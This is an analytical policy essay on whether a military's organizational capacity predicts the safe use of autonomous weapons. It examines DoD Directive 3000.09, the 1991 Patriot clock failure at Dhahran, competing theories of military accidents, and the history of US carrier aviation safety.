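# Organizational capacity and the safe military adoption of autonomous weapons

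## What organizational capacity means and what it is said to predict

Organizational capacity is a military's ability to write doctrine for a weapon, train and staff for it, buy and test it well, and learn from its failures. It may predict how safely a military will use autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets on their own. Suppose two militaries buy the same loitering munition, a small flying weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target. The first tests it with ordinary soldiers, in bad weather and against jamming, then writes rules for when crews may launch it and certifies each operator. The second issues it to units with only the manufacturer's manual. If organizational capacity does predict safe use, the first military should have fewer accidents.

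A well-drilled army may have fewer accidents with an autonomous weapon than a poorly drilled army using the same one, but drill cannot fully correct software that confuses tractors with tanks. A military fighting for survival may also launch the weapon in conditions it would have refused in peacetime, and a leader may order crews to ignore the rules. Organizational capacity is therefore a useful predictor only if it helps forecast accidents after accounting for the weapon's design, the pressure of war and leaders' orders. Most of the available evidence is American, and much of it concerns older or less autonomous systems.

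### Which weapons count

Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The US military has a precise definition in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), its policy on developing and fielding such weapons. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, even if software does the tracking, timing and final steering.

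The test is therefore who selects the target. The department counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific group, but not a model of tank. A munition that flies to a tank column an officer has picked is semi-autonomous, while the same munition sent to look for any tank of a given model is autonomous.

A remotely piloted drone is an aircraft that a person actively flies from somewhere else. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns against autonomous weapons, classes armed drones of this kind as semi-autonomous. Most of the drones in the Ukraine war are also semi-autonomous. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, found that they all still need at least one pilot, though some can continue toward a target the pilot has already chosen if jamming cuts their link to the pilot.

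Decision-support software recommends targets or actions, which a person then accepts or rejects. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, Maven's algorithm identifies targets and humans decide what to do with them. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, nonetheless argues that the whole chain of targeting software should be treated as a weapon system in its own right. The distinction between decision-support software and autonomous weapons matters for evidence as well as for law. Much of the experimental work on training concerns people who approve or reject a recommendation, and its results may not apply to people who launch a weapon and wait.

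A weapon with a human "in the loop" cannot attack until a person has chosen or approved the target, as when a drone pilot picks out a truck and steers the drone into it. A weapon with a human "on the loop" attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that defends ships, can work this way. If more missiles are coming in than the crew can handle, an operator switches on the automatic mode and the gun finds and shoots at them unaided.

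Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that roughly 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. The Patriot air-defence system and the Navy's Aegis combat system have modes in which they can engage targets without a person firing each shot. Horowitz also gives an example of a semi-autonomous weapon that nobody can supervise after launch. A pilot launches a missile at an enemy radar, and the missile later turns on its own seeker and homes in. It counts as semi-autonomous because the pilot chose the radar.

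Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that a person on the loop adds little in a fast fight, because short decision times and excessive trust in the machine turn supervision into rubber-stamping. It wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. But the proposal exempts time-critical defensive systems, where on-the-loop supervision is best established and time is shortest. Without that guaranteed time, the value of the operator's veto has to come from crew size, workload and practice, all of which the military controls.

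### Accident, misuse and loss of control

An accident is unintended harm from a system used for its intended purpose. For example, a crew defending an airfield against missiles might shoot down a friendly aircraft because the software labelled it a missile. Misuse is use that breaks the law or the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may fire), or that falls outside the conditions in which the weapon was tested. A commander misuses a munition tested only against tanks in open desert by launching it over a town, even if it hits the right vehicle. Loss of control means that a system acts in a way its operators did not intend and they cannot stop it in time. A drone might lose its data link, turn round and attack its own launch site while the crew's commands fail to reach it.

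One event can fall under more than one heading, and official categories group events differently. The Department of Defense uses "unintended engagement" for force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. This category includes the friendly aircraft and the runaway drone, but not a deliberate strike on an unlawful target, since the commander meant to hit it. The department's term "failure" is broader and includes operator error, coding mistakes, jamming and enemy deception. For the department, minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission, rather than reducing risk as far as possible.

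There is no reason to expect one predictor to work equally well for all of these. Better training could plausibly have saved the friendly aircraft, but it would do little to restrain a commander whose superiors want the rules broken.

### What an outsider could measure

"Capacity" is too vague to compare unless one divides it into parts that leave a record. The table lists six such parts, each with the closest duty in Directive 3000.09.

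| Part of capacity | Observable signs | Duty in the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | Manuals on when and how to use the weapon | Doctrine and tactics for each system, with periodic review |
| Training | Hours per operator, pass rates, certificates | Certification that operators have trained in the system's capabilities, doctrine and tactics |
| Staffing | Career fields, crew sizes, vacancies | Talent management for testers, but no crew sizes |
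| Procurement | Contract terms, users' part in the design, time from prototype to fielding | Legal review, plus two senior approvals for some weapons |
| Operational testing | Trials by typical users in realistic conditions, testers' budgets | Realistic trials against enemy countermeasures, and new tests after changes |
| Incident reporting | Logs of failures and near misses, published investigations | Data collection and monitoring after fielding, but no public log |

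Several of these are changing in the United States. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on a November 30, 2026 memo about a new four-star headquarters for the military's scattered drone efforts. The memo set December 4 as the date for directing the services on career fields for robotics, and October 1, 2027 for the command's initial capability. So the Pentagon is still working out who will specialize in these systems while it buys them. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees realistic trials, by two-thirds.

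Incident reporting is the hardest part of organizational capacity for outsiders to observe. The Pentagon has said little about which weapons have gone through its review, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A draft defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June 2026 would create a repository for system failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

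Even good records can mislead. Training hours measure effort, but crews can use them badly. A military that reports its near misses honestly will look less safe than one that hides them. If an analyst judges a military's capacity to be high because it has had few accidents, using that capacity to explain or predict its safety is circular. Analysts therefore have to measure capacity first, using data other than accident records.

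### Two meanings of "bottleneck"

Writers on military AI often call organizations the bottleneck, usually meaning that organizational capacity limits how fast a military can adopt a technology. Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory ties the spread of an innovation to its cost and to the organizational change it demands. Steckler, who builds on this theory, names eight barriers to autonomous drones in the US military, including cultural inertia, slow bureaucracy, weak industry, and the work of fitting new systems into old units. Steckler also gives an example unrelated to weapons, a new fitness test that the US Army began developing in 2013 and finalized in June 2025.

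The other meaning is that capacity limits how safely a military can adopt autonomous weapons. The worry is that a military could easily acquire a weapon and put it into service before anyone knows how to use it.

Evidence that organizational capacity speeds adoption does not show that it makes adoption safer. Studies of adoption speed measure dates and quantities, but a study of safety must measure accidents relative to use. If one military launches 1,000 munitions and has ten accidents, while a slower adopter launches 100 and has two, the slower adopter has fewer accidents but twice the accident rate. That rate could not be inferred from evidence that poor organization slowed its adoption.

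Worse, the same institution can count as a hindrance under one meaning of capacity and a protection under the other. Steckler lists testing and oversight as barriers but advises modernizing rather than eliminating them, because gutting them could endanger soldiers and discourage adoption. Steckler also expects a major war to lower most of the barriers, partly through quicker reviews. That would speed up adoption, but it could plausibly make the weapons less safe.

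Horowitz gives a reason to think the two meanings may overlap. He told Schneider that unreliable weapons do not work well, and that commanders and operators whose lives depend on a weapon have strong incentives to make sure it works. If so, the organizational work that makes a weapon useful would also make it safe. This argument is weaker for harm to civilians, which the operator may never see, than for failures that hurt the crew or lose the battle. Horowitz doubts that senior leaders who rely on decision-support software have the same incentives and training.

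### Directive 3000.09 and its update

The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Its central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a human in the loop. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, a division chief in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that existing policy required a person in the decision cycle to authorize an engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says "he is simply wrong". The directive also does not ban any particular weapon, as Horowitz told reporters when the revision came out (Breaking Defense, 2023).

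It imposes duties on testing, training and doctrine for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and requires a review for a narrower group of weapons. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve a weapon in this group before formal development. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

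At the first review, officials check that the design and the plans for using the weapon account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The weapon must be able to keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intends, and if it can't, it must break off or ask an operator. At the second review, officials check the results of trials in realistic conditions and whether training and doctrine are adequate. They also check that trained operators can readily understand the controls, that there is a way to notice when the weapon's surroundings or use have changed, and that engineers can quickly reprogram the system if it behaves in unintended ways.

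Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, as are certain non-lethal weapons for use against equipment. Operator-supervised systems are also exempt if they defend uncrewed vehicles, or if they defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against incoming missiles and similar threats. The exemption for air and missile defence covers the kind of system in which fatal accidents have already happened, as Americans for Responsible Innovation point out. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Legislators have drafted a provision that would require the secretary of defense to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days, according to a summary by the Emerging Technology Observatory.

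Human Rights Watch judged the 2023 version of the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Responding to a related worry, Horowitz, who has a stake in the policy, says critics are looking to the wrong document, because the directive governs how the Pentagon develops and fields weapons, while separate rules rooted in the law of war govern decisions to use force. He is mostly right, but in the directive the Department of Defense also tells commanders to use each weapon in a manner consistent with its testing, training and approval, which is a rule against one form of misuse. For the two armies with the same munition, the directive reflects an official assumption that preparation prevents accidents, but it is not evidence that the assumption is correct.

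On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the 2023 text and ordered a review every year after that. The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Trump's AI mandate* marked the week of the deadline but did not describe a new text. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Pentagon had issued one. It may have done so without announcing it, but the 2023 version remains the latest available to the public.

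In the memorandum, the White House wants agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also wants rigorous testing, standard test methods and an AI training curriculum. A week after the signing, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to warn that weaker reviews would risk friendly fire and civilian deaths. Gallego added that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident so that an ally would close its bases to American forces. These are a critic's forecasts, presented without accident data.

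Congress may settle part of the matter first. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's draft would write the existing review into law and specify that human judgment requires operators who can supervise and stop the system, a fail-safe return to manual control, and records of how the system selected its targets.

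## Theories that link military organizations to accidents

Directive 3000.09 assumes that a well-prepared military has fewer accidents, but scholars disagree about this. One school holds that a good organization can run almost any hazardous machine safely, and another that some machines will eventually fail no matter who runs them. More recent work traces the decisive mistakes to the weapon's design, years before soldiers use it. A failure from the 1991 Gulf War is a good case for comparing these views because its technical cause is simple enough to work out by hand and investigators established who knew about it and when.

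### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air-defence battery covering the area never fired. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the official account by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer kept time.

At Dhahran, the Patriot failed to stop a deadly enemy attack, but the same kind of fault could just as easily make a weapon fire at the wrong target. The Patriot is one of the systems that can engage targets without a person firing each shot.

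A Patriot's radar first searches its whole beam. When it detects something that might be a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be next and then searches only that patch of sky, called the range gate. The computer classifies the object as a Scud if it appears inside the gate and discards everything outside, so if the gate is in the wrong place, it discards the missile too.

The prediction depends on the missile's velocity and the time of the last radar detection. The Patriot's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second, so the computer had to multiply by one-tenth to get seconds. One-tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one-third has none in decimals, and the computer's registers cut it off at 24 bits. *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (Skeel, 1992) gives the resulting error as 2⁻²⁰ of the time elapsed, or slightly less than one part in a million. Alpha Battery,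 the unit responsible, had been running for about 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, so the error was about 0.3433 seconds.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in range gate (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These are GAO's figures. The shift is the clock error multiplied by the missile's speed, which is about 2,000 meters per second in these figures. (GAO elsewhere gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, which would make the last shift about 575 meters.) The Patriot lost its target once the gate had shifted by 50 percent, which happened after about 20 hours.

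A clock that is wrong by the same fraction everywhere should do little harm, because the computer uses only the interval between two radar pulses, and most of the error disappears when it subtracts one time from the other. Skeel explains that the errors did not cancel because programmers had put a more accurate time conversion in only some of the half-dozen or so places that needed it. The computer was therefore subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one.

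The Army had known of the problem for two weeks. Israeli commanders attached data recorders to their own Patriots, and on February 11 the Army's Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data showing a 20 percent shift in the gate after eight hours. American commanders had declined to use recorders because they feared that the devices might shut the system down. The error grows in proportion to time, so it would reach 50 percent at 20 hours, but the project office did not calculate this. Its officials assumed that other users were not running their Patriots for eight hours or more at a time. They wrote a correction anyway and released it on February 16. Five days later they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not specify a number of hours. Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock to zero.

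GAO found that the corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), which drew on internal Army documents, reported that it arrived in Saudi Arabia on February 24. Both dates can be right, since the software could have entered the country two days before it reached Dhahran. The newspaper also reported that crews received no alert. This is harder to reconcile with the message of February 21, though that message gave no number and so was of little use to them. Army investigators called the software fault the most likely cause but said that nobody would ever know for sure. Skeel adds that there were serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds, so the barracks might have been hit even if the clock had been correct.

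### Who adopts a weapon, and who adopts it safely

Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory has two variables, financial intensity and organizational capital. Financial intensity is how much money an innovation takes to adopt, which depends on its unit price and on whether the technology also has commercial uses. *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's summary of the theory, describes organizational capital as what a military needs to absorb changes in recruiting, training or operations. An innovation requires more of this capital when it changes what a military regards as its main job or threatens the standing of its elite, such as fighter pilots in an air force. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) applies both variables to AI.

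An innovation that is expensive is not always organizationally hard to adopt. According to *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of the 2010 book in which Horowitz set out the theory, he treats nuclear weapons as very expensive but organizationally easy to adopt. Suicide bombing costs little but is organizationally hard, and he uses this to explain why al-Qaeda adopted it while long-established groups such as the Provisional IRA never did. Carrier warfare is both expensive and organizationally hard, and most countries preferred to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles.

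The theory predicts that autonomous weapons will spread unevenly. Software is easier to copy than hardware, and technologies with commercial markets spread faster than purely military ones, so small munitions built from commercial parts should reach many militaries. Swarms that replace crewed aircraft should spread more slowly, at least among leading air forces, because they threaten the careers of those forces' leaders. Horowitz gives the X-47B as an example of such resistance. The US military declined to fund production of this drone, which could take off from and land on a carrier by itself.

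In all these cases, Horowitz seeks to explain whether a military adopts an innovation, according to *Book Review* in the Yale Review of International Studies. His model does not include accidents. He comes closest to addressing them in the 2018 article, where he remarks that leading militaries will need trained staff to check the quality and reliability of AI applications. Dhahran shows that a military can adopt a system quickly without using it safely. The Army owned an expensive system, moved it to a new theater, used it against a type of missile it had never fought, and modified the software six times during the conflict.

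One can derive a separate hypothesis from the theory, that a military will have more accidents with a weapon that demands more organizational capacity than the military has. If so, the problem should be worse for cheap weapons than for expensive ones. Aircraft carriers cost so much that few of the navies least able to run them ever bought any, but an ill-prepared army can afford many loitering munitions.

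The hypothesis is also open to doubt because organizational capital in Horowitz's sense is largely an ability to change. He expects younger militaries to adopt sooner, and he attributes slow adoption by some terrorist groups partly to layers of decision-makers with vetoes. A veto that slows adoption may also stop an unsafe weapon, as may the testing offices that Steckler lists as barriers.

### Normal accidents and identical software

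The sociologist Charles Perrow set out normal accident theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, the parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each failure sets off the next before anyone has time to step in. Good management can't fully prevent these accidents, because tight coupling requires central control but complexity requires people on the spot to decide for themselves.

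Perrow's best-known example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes how moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps came on, but someone had left a valve in the emergency system closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it was closed. Then a second valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. All of this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one.

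The political scientist Scott Sagan extended the argument to nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). *Machine Failing*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, illustrates it with a false alert from 1979. Missile-warning computers reported a major Soviet attack, and the United States began preparing to retaliate. Someone had loaded a training tape just as a circuit at a ground station briefly failed. Also by chance, the last genuine block of messages was numbered 001 and the first block on the tape was numbered 002, so the tape continued the numbering of the real data.

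Scharre, a defense analyst, applies Perrow's theory to autonomous weapons. He accepts that better design, testing and training reduce the risk of accidents, but he does not think they can remove it. Software, for example, can still contain errors after rigorous testing. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which such testing has in some cases cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines, so even the lower rates would leave between 2,000 and 10,000 errors.

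He also asks how much damage a failing weapon could do before a person stops it. This depends on the warhead, the ammunition aboard, the area the weapon can reach and the delay before anyone can intervene. The HARM, an American anti-radar missile, flies for about four and a half minutes toward a radar that a pilot has picked. The Harpy, an autonomous loitering munition, can hunt for radars for more than two and a half hours. If the same flaw made both mistake friendly radars for enemy ones, the Harpy would have far more chances to find a wrong target. A reusable autonomous drone with several missiles could go on attacking wrong targets until it had fired them all.

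Scharre's most distinctive point is that identical weapons can all fail at once because they share the same software flaws. For example, when eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, all their onboard computer systems shut down. Thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at once, because people make different mistakes.

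A clean record is much weaker evidence of safety for identical autonomous weapons than for human crews, because identical weapons can share a flaw. Suppose that a military launches 1,000 munitions in each operation and that each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of attacking the wrong target. If the errors are independent, there will be about one per operation, and the chance of ten or more in the same operation is below one in a million. If instead all the munitions share a flaw, and the conditions that trigger it arise in one operation out of 1,000, the average is still one error per operation, but the errors come 1,000 at a time. The military would then have about a 61 percent chance of completing its first 500 operations without an error. An enemy who finds the trigger can also produce the conditions on purpose.

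The Patriot batteries shared a flaw of this kind, a clock error in their software. Whether it caused a failure in a given battery depended on how long the crew had run the system without restarting it.

Perrow's theory is hard to test in its plainest form, because almost any record is compatible with the claim that an accident will happen over a long enough period. A more useful version would be that complex and tightly coupled weapons have higher accident rates than simple ones, even when equally good organizations operate them.

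### High reliability and practical drift

High reliability theorists such as Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts study organizations that run dangerous and complicated machines for years with very few accidents. The usual examples are the US Navy's nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers, and field studies aboard carriers supplied much of the early evidence. The theorists credit these organizations' habits of deferring to whoever knows most about a problem and studying their own failures. Authority can also shift between the center and the crew as the situation requires, which is their answer to Perrow's claim that no organization can be both centralized and decentralized.

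This theory gives organizational capacity the most weight. It predicts that the same autonomous weapon will have different accident rates in different units, and that a unit's rate will fall as the unit gains experience and learns from near misses.

High reliability theory may not transfer well to combat. Ding points out that many of the military operations behind the theory were non-combat ones, in which commanders could keep other goals from compromising safety. Carrier crews also launch and land aircraft constantly and see at once when something goes wrong. By contrast, a crew that sends a loitering munition out of radio range may never learn what it hit. Deferring to the most experienced operator also does not help if that operator cannot communicate with the weapon.

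Good habits can also decay without anyone noticing. On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down. According to New World Encyclopedia's *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*, all 26 people aboard died, and an American radar aircraft was controlling the fighters at the time. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, an Army officer with a doctorate in organizational behavior, attributed the shootdown partly to practical drift, which the book's publisher, Princeton University Press, describes as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

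Drift could also occur with an autonomous weapon. Suppose the manual requires crews to reload the map of no-fire zones before every launch. Reloading takes ten minutes and the map seldom changes, so after a few months the crews do it only once a day. This causes no problems until a friendly unit moves at noon and the loaded map is out of date. An inspector who had read the manual and checked the operators' certificates would have found nothing wrong. Doctrine and certification are among the easiest parts of organizational capacity for an outsider to measure, but if Snook is right, they can be poor evidence of what crews do.

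Drift also complicates high reliability theory. Proponents of the theory count it as a strength when experienced operators bypass a procedure that does not fit the situation, but Snook's drift can begin with the same behavior. It presumably matters whether the operators report the shortcut, so that someone can change the rule or explain why it exists.

*The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, explains the 1994 Black Hawk case differently from Snook. It looks for inadequate control over safety at each level of the system, technical as well as social. Careful analysts can explain one accident in different ways, which is a reason for caution about what any single case can prove. Snook's idea of drift is also easy to apply too early. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and within the month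 Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *Lessons from the Red Sea* (2024) had compared the incident to the Black Hawk case. Showing that drift had occurred would require evidence of how the crew's routines had changed over time.

Drift explains little of what happened at Dhahran, because there was apparently no written rule about restarts for Alpha Battery to drift from. According to The Seattle Times, crews usually switched their computers off briefly after several hours, but nobody had understood that running them continuously did harm.

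### Software development and the operator

Ding thinks normal accident theory and high reliability theory start too late, because they concentrate on what happens once a military is using a system. His software development lifecycle theory starts with the contract for the software. Military software has typically followed a "waterfall" model, in which officials fix the requirements first and contractors then design and write the program. Operators first try the program near the end, when changing the basic design is slow and expensive. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps that found that 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions came at the concept stage.

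He describes three paths from this way of buying software to an accident:

- **Confusing controls.** Designers who rarely hear from operators build displays and controls that people misread or mishandle under stress. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, told Ding that an early Patriot interface was so sensitive that an insect could land on it and change the settings. The Army had already spent the money, so it fielded the interface anyway.
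- **Undiscovered weaknesses.** Developers who do not know how soldiers will use a system cannot look for the faults that such use will expose.
- **Known problems that stay unfixed.** Testers or operators find a hazard, but by then reworking the design would cost too much or take too long.

Ding opens with the Patriot failure at Dhahran, which fits the second path well. The Army and its contractor, Raytheon, had built the Patriot to defend Europe against aircraft and to stay in one place for only a few hours. In Saudi Arabia, crews kept it in fixed positions for days without knowing why that mattered, and the engineers did not know they were doing so.

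Ding argues that neither older theory can explain the case. He says it was not a normal accident, because specialists understood the cause and had a fix. He also says the Army could not have prevented it by improving its culture and structure, because the malfunction came from the disconnect between the soldiers who used the software and the contractors who wrote it.

Perrow's theory of normal accidents fits the early stage of the 1991 Patriot failure at Dhahran better than the period from February 11 onward. In the early stage, a half-finished software upgrade combined with a 1970s computer design and an unplanned mission to produce an error that apparently surprised everyone. By February 11, the Army was dealing with a single fault that grew linearly, and it had two weeks to act.

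His case against high reliability theory is much weaker. The Patriot Project Office belonged to the Army, so part of the disconnect was between two Army organizations. American commanders turned down the recorders that let the Israelis find the problem. The project office guessed how long crews ran their computers when it could have asked them, and its warning didn't give a number of hours. High reliability theorists would look for these failures to learn and to consult people with relevant experience. An instruction to restart every few hours would probably have kept the clock accurate enough without any change to how the Army bought software. Dhahran is better evidence that bad procurement and poor communication reinforce each other than that procurement alone was to blame.

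Ding's wider evidence consists of three accidents involving American automated systems and one success, in which an Air Force team that worked closely with users kept its planning software running during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. These cases cannot show how much the waterfall process raises the risk of accidents. If most American military software was built that way, so were many systems that never had a serious accident. Measuring the added risk would require comparing accident rates across systems built in different ways. Ding notes that the Kabul example covers a single mission, and that even closely involved operators cannot foresee every use.

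Ding's theory predicts fewer accidents with autonomous weapons where operators help set the requirements and engineers can issue corrections quickly. It also predicts that even highly skilled crews will keep having accidents if their service handles procurement poorly. Many small drones already get frequent software updates, which should reduce accidents if the theory is right. But each update can also introduce a new error across the whole fleet, so quick corrections are safer only if testing keeps up.

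### Competition and pressure from leaders

These organizational factors may matter little when a government is in a hurry. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) argues that countries were not in an AI arms race in the strict sense, because American military research on AI was only about 0.7 percent of the defense budget in 2020. But he thinks militaries that believe they are racing may skip tests to field a weapon first, and that their rivals may then do the same. He calls this a "race to the bottom" on safety. Competition could also speed up combat. If one side lets its machines decide faster than people can, the other may feel it has to do the same, even if the machines decide badly.

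His main example of skipped testing is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under schedule pressure, the program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition called vortex ring state. In April 2000, that condition caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The program's manager said that "meeting a funding deadline was more important" than doing as much testing as possible. This is strong evidence that hurry can lead to fatal accidents, but the hurry came from a budget deadline, so the case does not show that competition with a foreign rival has the same effect.

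Even slow bureaucracies can rush a weapon into production. The F-35 took 25 years to go from concept to first operational deployment, yet the Pentagon put it into production before its first test flight. Militaries also tolerate a level of accidents that civilian industries might not. Accidents caused nearly 32 percent of deaths among American service members between 2006 and 2020. Scharre, however, agrees with Horowitz that commanders want weapons they can trust, and adds that military specifications often require sturdier equipment than commercial ones do.

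It is hard to separate the effects of pressure from those of organizational capacity. When a program runs a third of its planned tests, one can blame the deadline or an organization too weak to resist it, and Scharre's own remedy is to strengthen the military's testing. If pressure overrides everything else, good and bad organizations should have similar accident rates in a crisis, whereas if capacity matters, the better ones should go longer without accidents under the same deadline. Checking this would require measures of their testing and training from before the crisis.

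GAO reported that wartime transport delayed the corrected software's arrival at Dhahran, and installing any new version meant shutting a battery down for at least an hour or two. But wartime urgency also helped, since the project office released its correction five days after receiving the Israeli data. The crew could have fitted a restart, which took at most 90 seconds, into almost any schedule if someone had told them it was necessary.

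Ding compares three of these theories by the actors they emphasize and the timing of the decisions that matter. The table below extends the comparison to the other theories and to autonomous weapons. The safety hypothesis in its first row is built on Horowitz's theory, but Horowitz does not make that claim himself.

| Theory | What should predict accidents | What investigators should find | What would count against it |
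|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption capacity, extended to safety | A weapon that demands more organizational change than the military can absorb | Units that have the weapon but lack the staff, training or tactics for it | Militaries that adapt easily have as many accidents per use as those that struggle |
| Normal accidents | Complexity and tight coupling in the weapon | Small failures that combined in an unforeseen way | Simple weapons fail as often as complex ones in similar hands |
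| High reliability | Inexperience, rigid authority and failure to learn | Poorly trained operators and neglected near misses | Excellent and poor crews have the same accident rate with the same weapon |
| Practical drift | Long periods in which nobody checks practice against procedure | Local routines that differ from the manual | Accidents are just as common in units that follow the manual |
| Software development lifecycle | Little or late involvement of operators in design | Confusing controls, or a hazard that developers could have found or fixed earlier | Systems designed with operators fail as often as the rest |
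| Competition and pressure | Deadlines, rivalry, war or orders to hurry | Skipped tests and waived reviews | Capable organizations keep their accident rates steady under pressure |

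## How carrier aviation became safer

Horowitz uses the aircraft carrier to show that a technology's effect can depend as much on how organizations use it as on the technology itself, and the high reliability theorists use it to show that a well-run crew can do very dangerous work with few accidents. The US Navy's accident figures allow a partial check of these claims because they go back to the early 1950s, when the Navy had more than 30 times as many serious accidents per flight hour as it has now. The check is only partial because the Navy's ships and planes also improved over those decades.

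### What a navy had to learn

Britain's Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918, but it was the best in the world at fighting with battleships and at first wanted carrier aircraft only as spotters for them. The Japanese and American navies transformed naval warfare by using the carrier as a mobile airfield. Horowitz's comparison is about fighting power, however, and the navies that adopted carriers more fully did not necessarily fly more safely. Rubel (2010) writes in *The U.S. Navy's Transition to Jets* that the accident rate in American naval aviation before the Second World War was hardly lower than in the disastrous early years of jets.

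A carrier's crew has to launch, land, park, fuel and arm aircraft on a small, moving deck. Even parking is hard. When three Berkeley researchers studied American carriers in the 1980s, one of them tried arranging aircraft on the scale model that crews use for planning, and jammed them so tightly that a real crew would have had to push a plane over the side. The team's article, *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987), adds that when jets arrived, crews had to relearn launching, landing and parking with no books to guide them and nowhere to practice but at sea.

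Rubel, a former naval aviator, describes a transfer of jets that went badly during the Korean War. A carrier group's staff arranged to move 64 Panther jets from a carrier leaving the theater to one that had just arrived. The weather was bad at the airfields ashore, and heavy seas were pitching the carriers' decks. The staff had not allowed for how quickly jets burn fuel, so the pilots had to land on the two carriers before they ran out, and they wrecked many of the planes. A staff officer remembered the admiral putting his head down on his hands and shaking.

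Pilots also had to unlearn habits. Propeller planes all flew in much the same way, so naval aviators had switched between types informally, with few written procedures, and they took considerable pride in their daring. Jets were faster and more complicated, which made improvising more dangerous. Rubel says the culture took more than a decade to adapt to the technology. Experience could even be a handicap. When the Navy replaced a propeller-driven submarine hunter with a jet, he noticed that the senior pilots seemed to struggle most.

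### The accident record

Writers on naval safety usually quote the loss of 776 aircraft in 1954. Rubel, whose accident statistics come from the Naval Safety Center's database, reports that 535 crew members died that year. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* also attributes the 776 losses to the US Navy. The figure is reliable, but it covers all Navy and Marine Corps flying, not just carrier accidents. According to Rubel, the accident rate for carrier-based combat aircraft was much higher than the overall rate.

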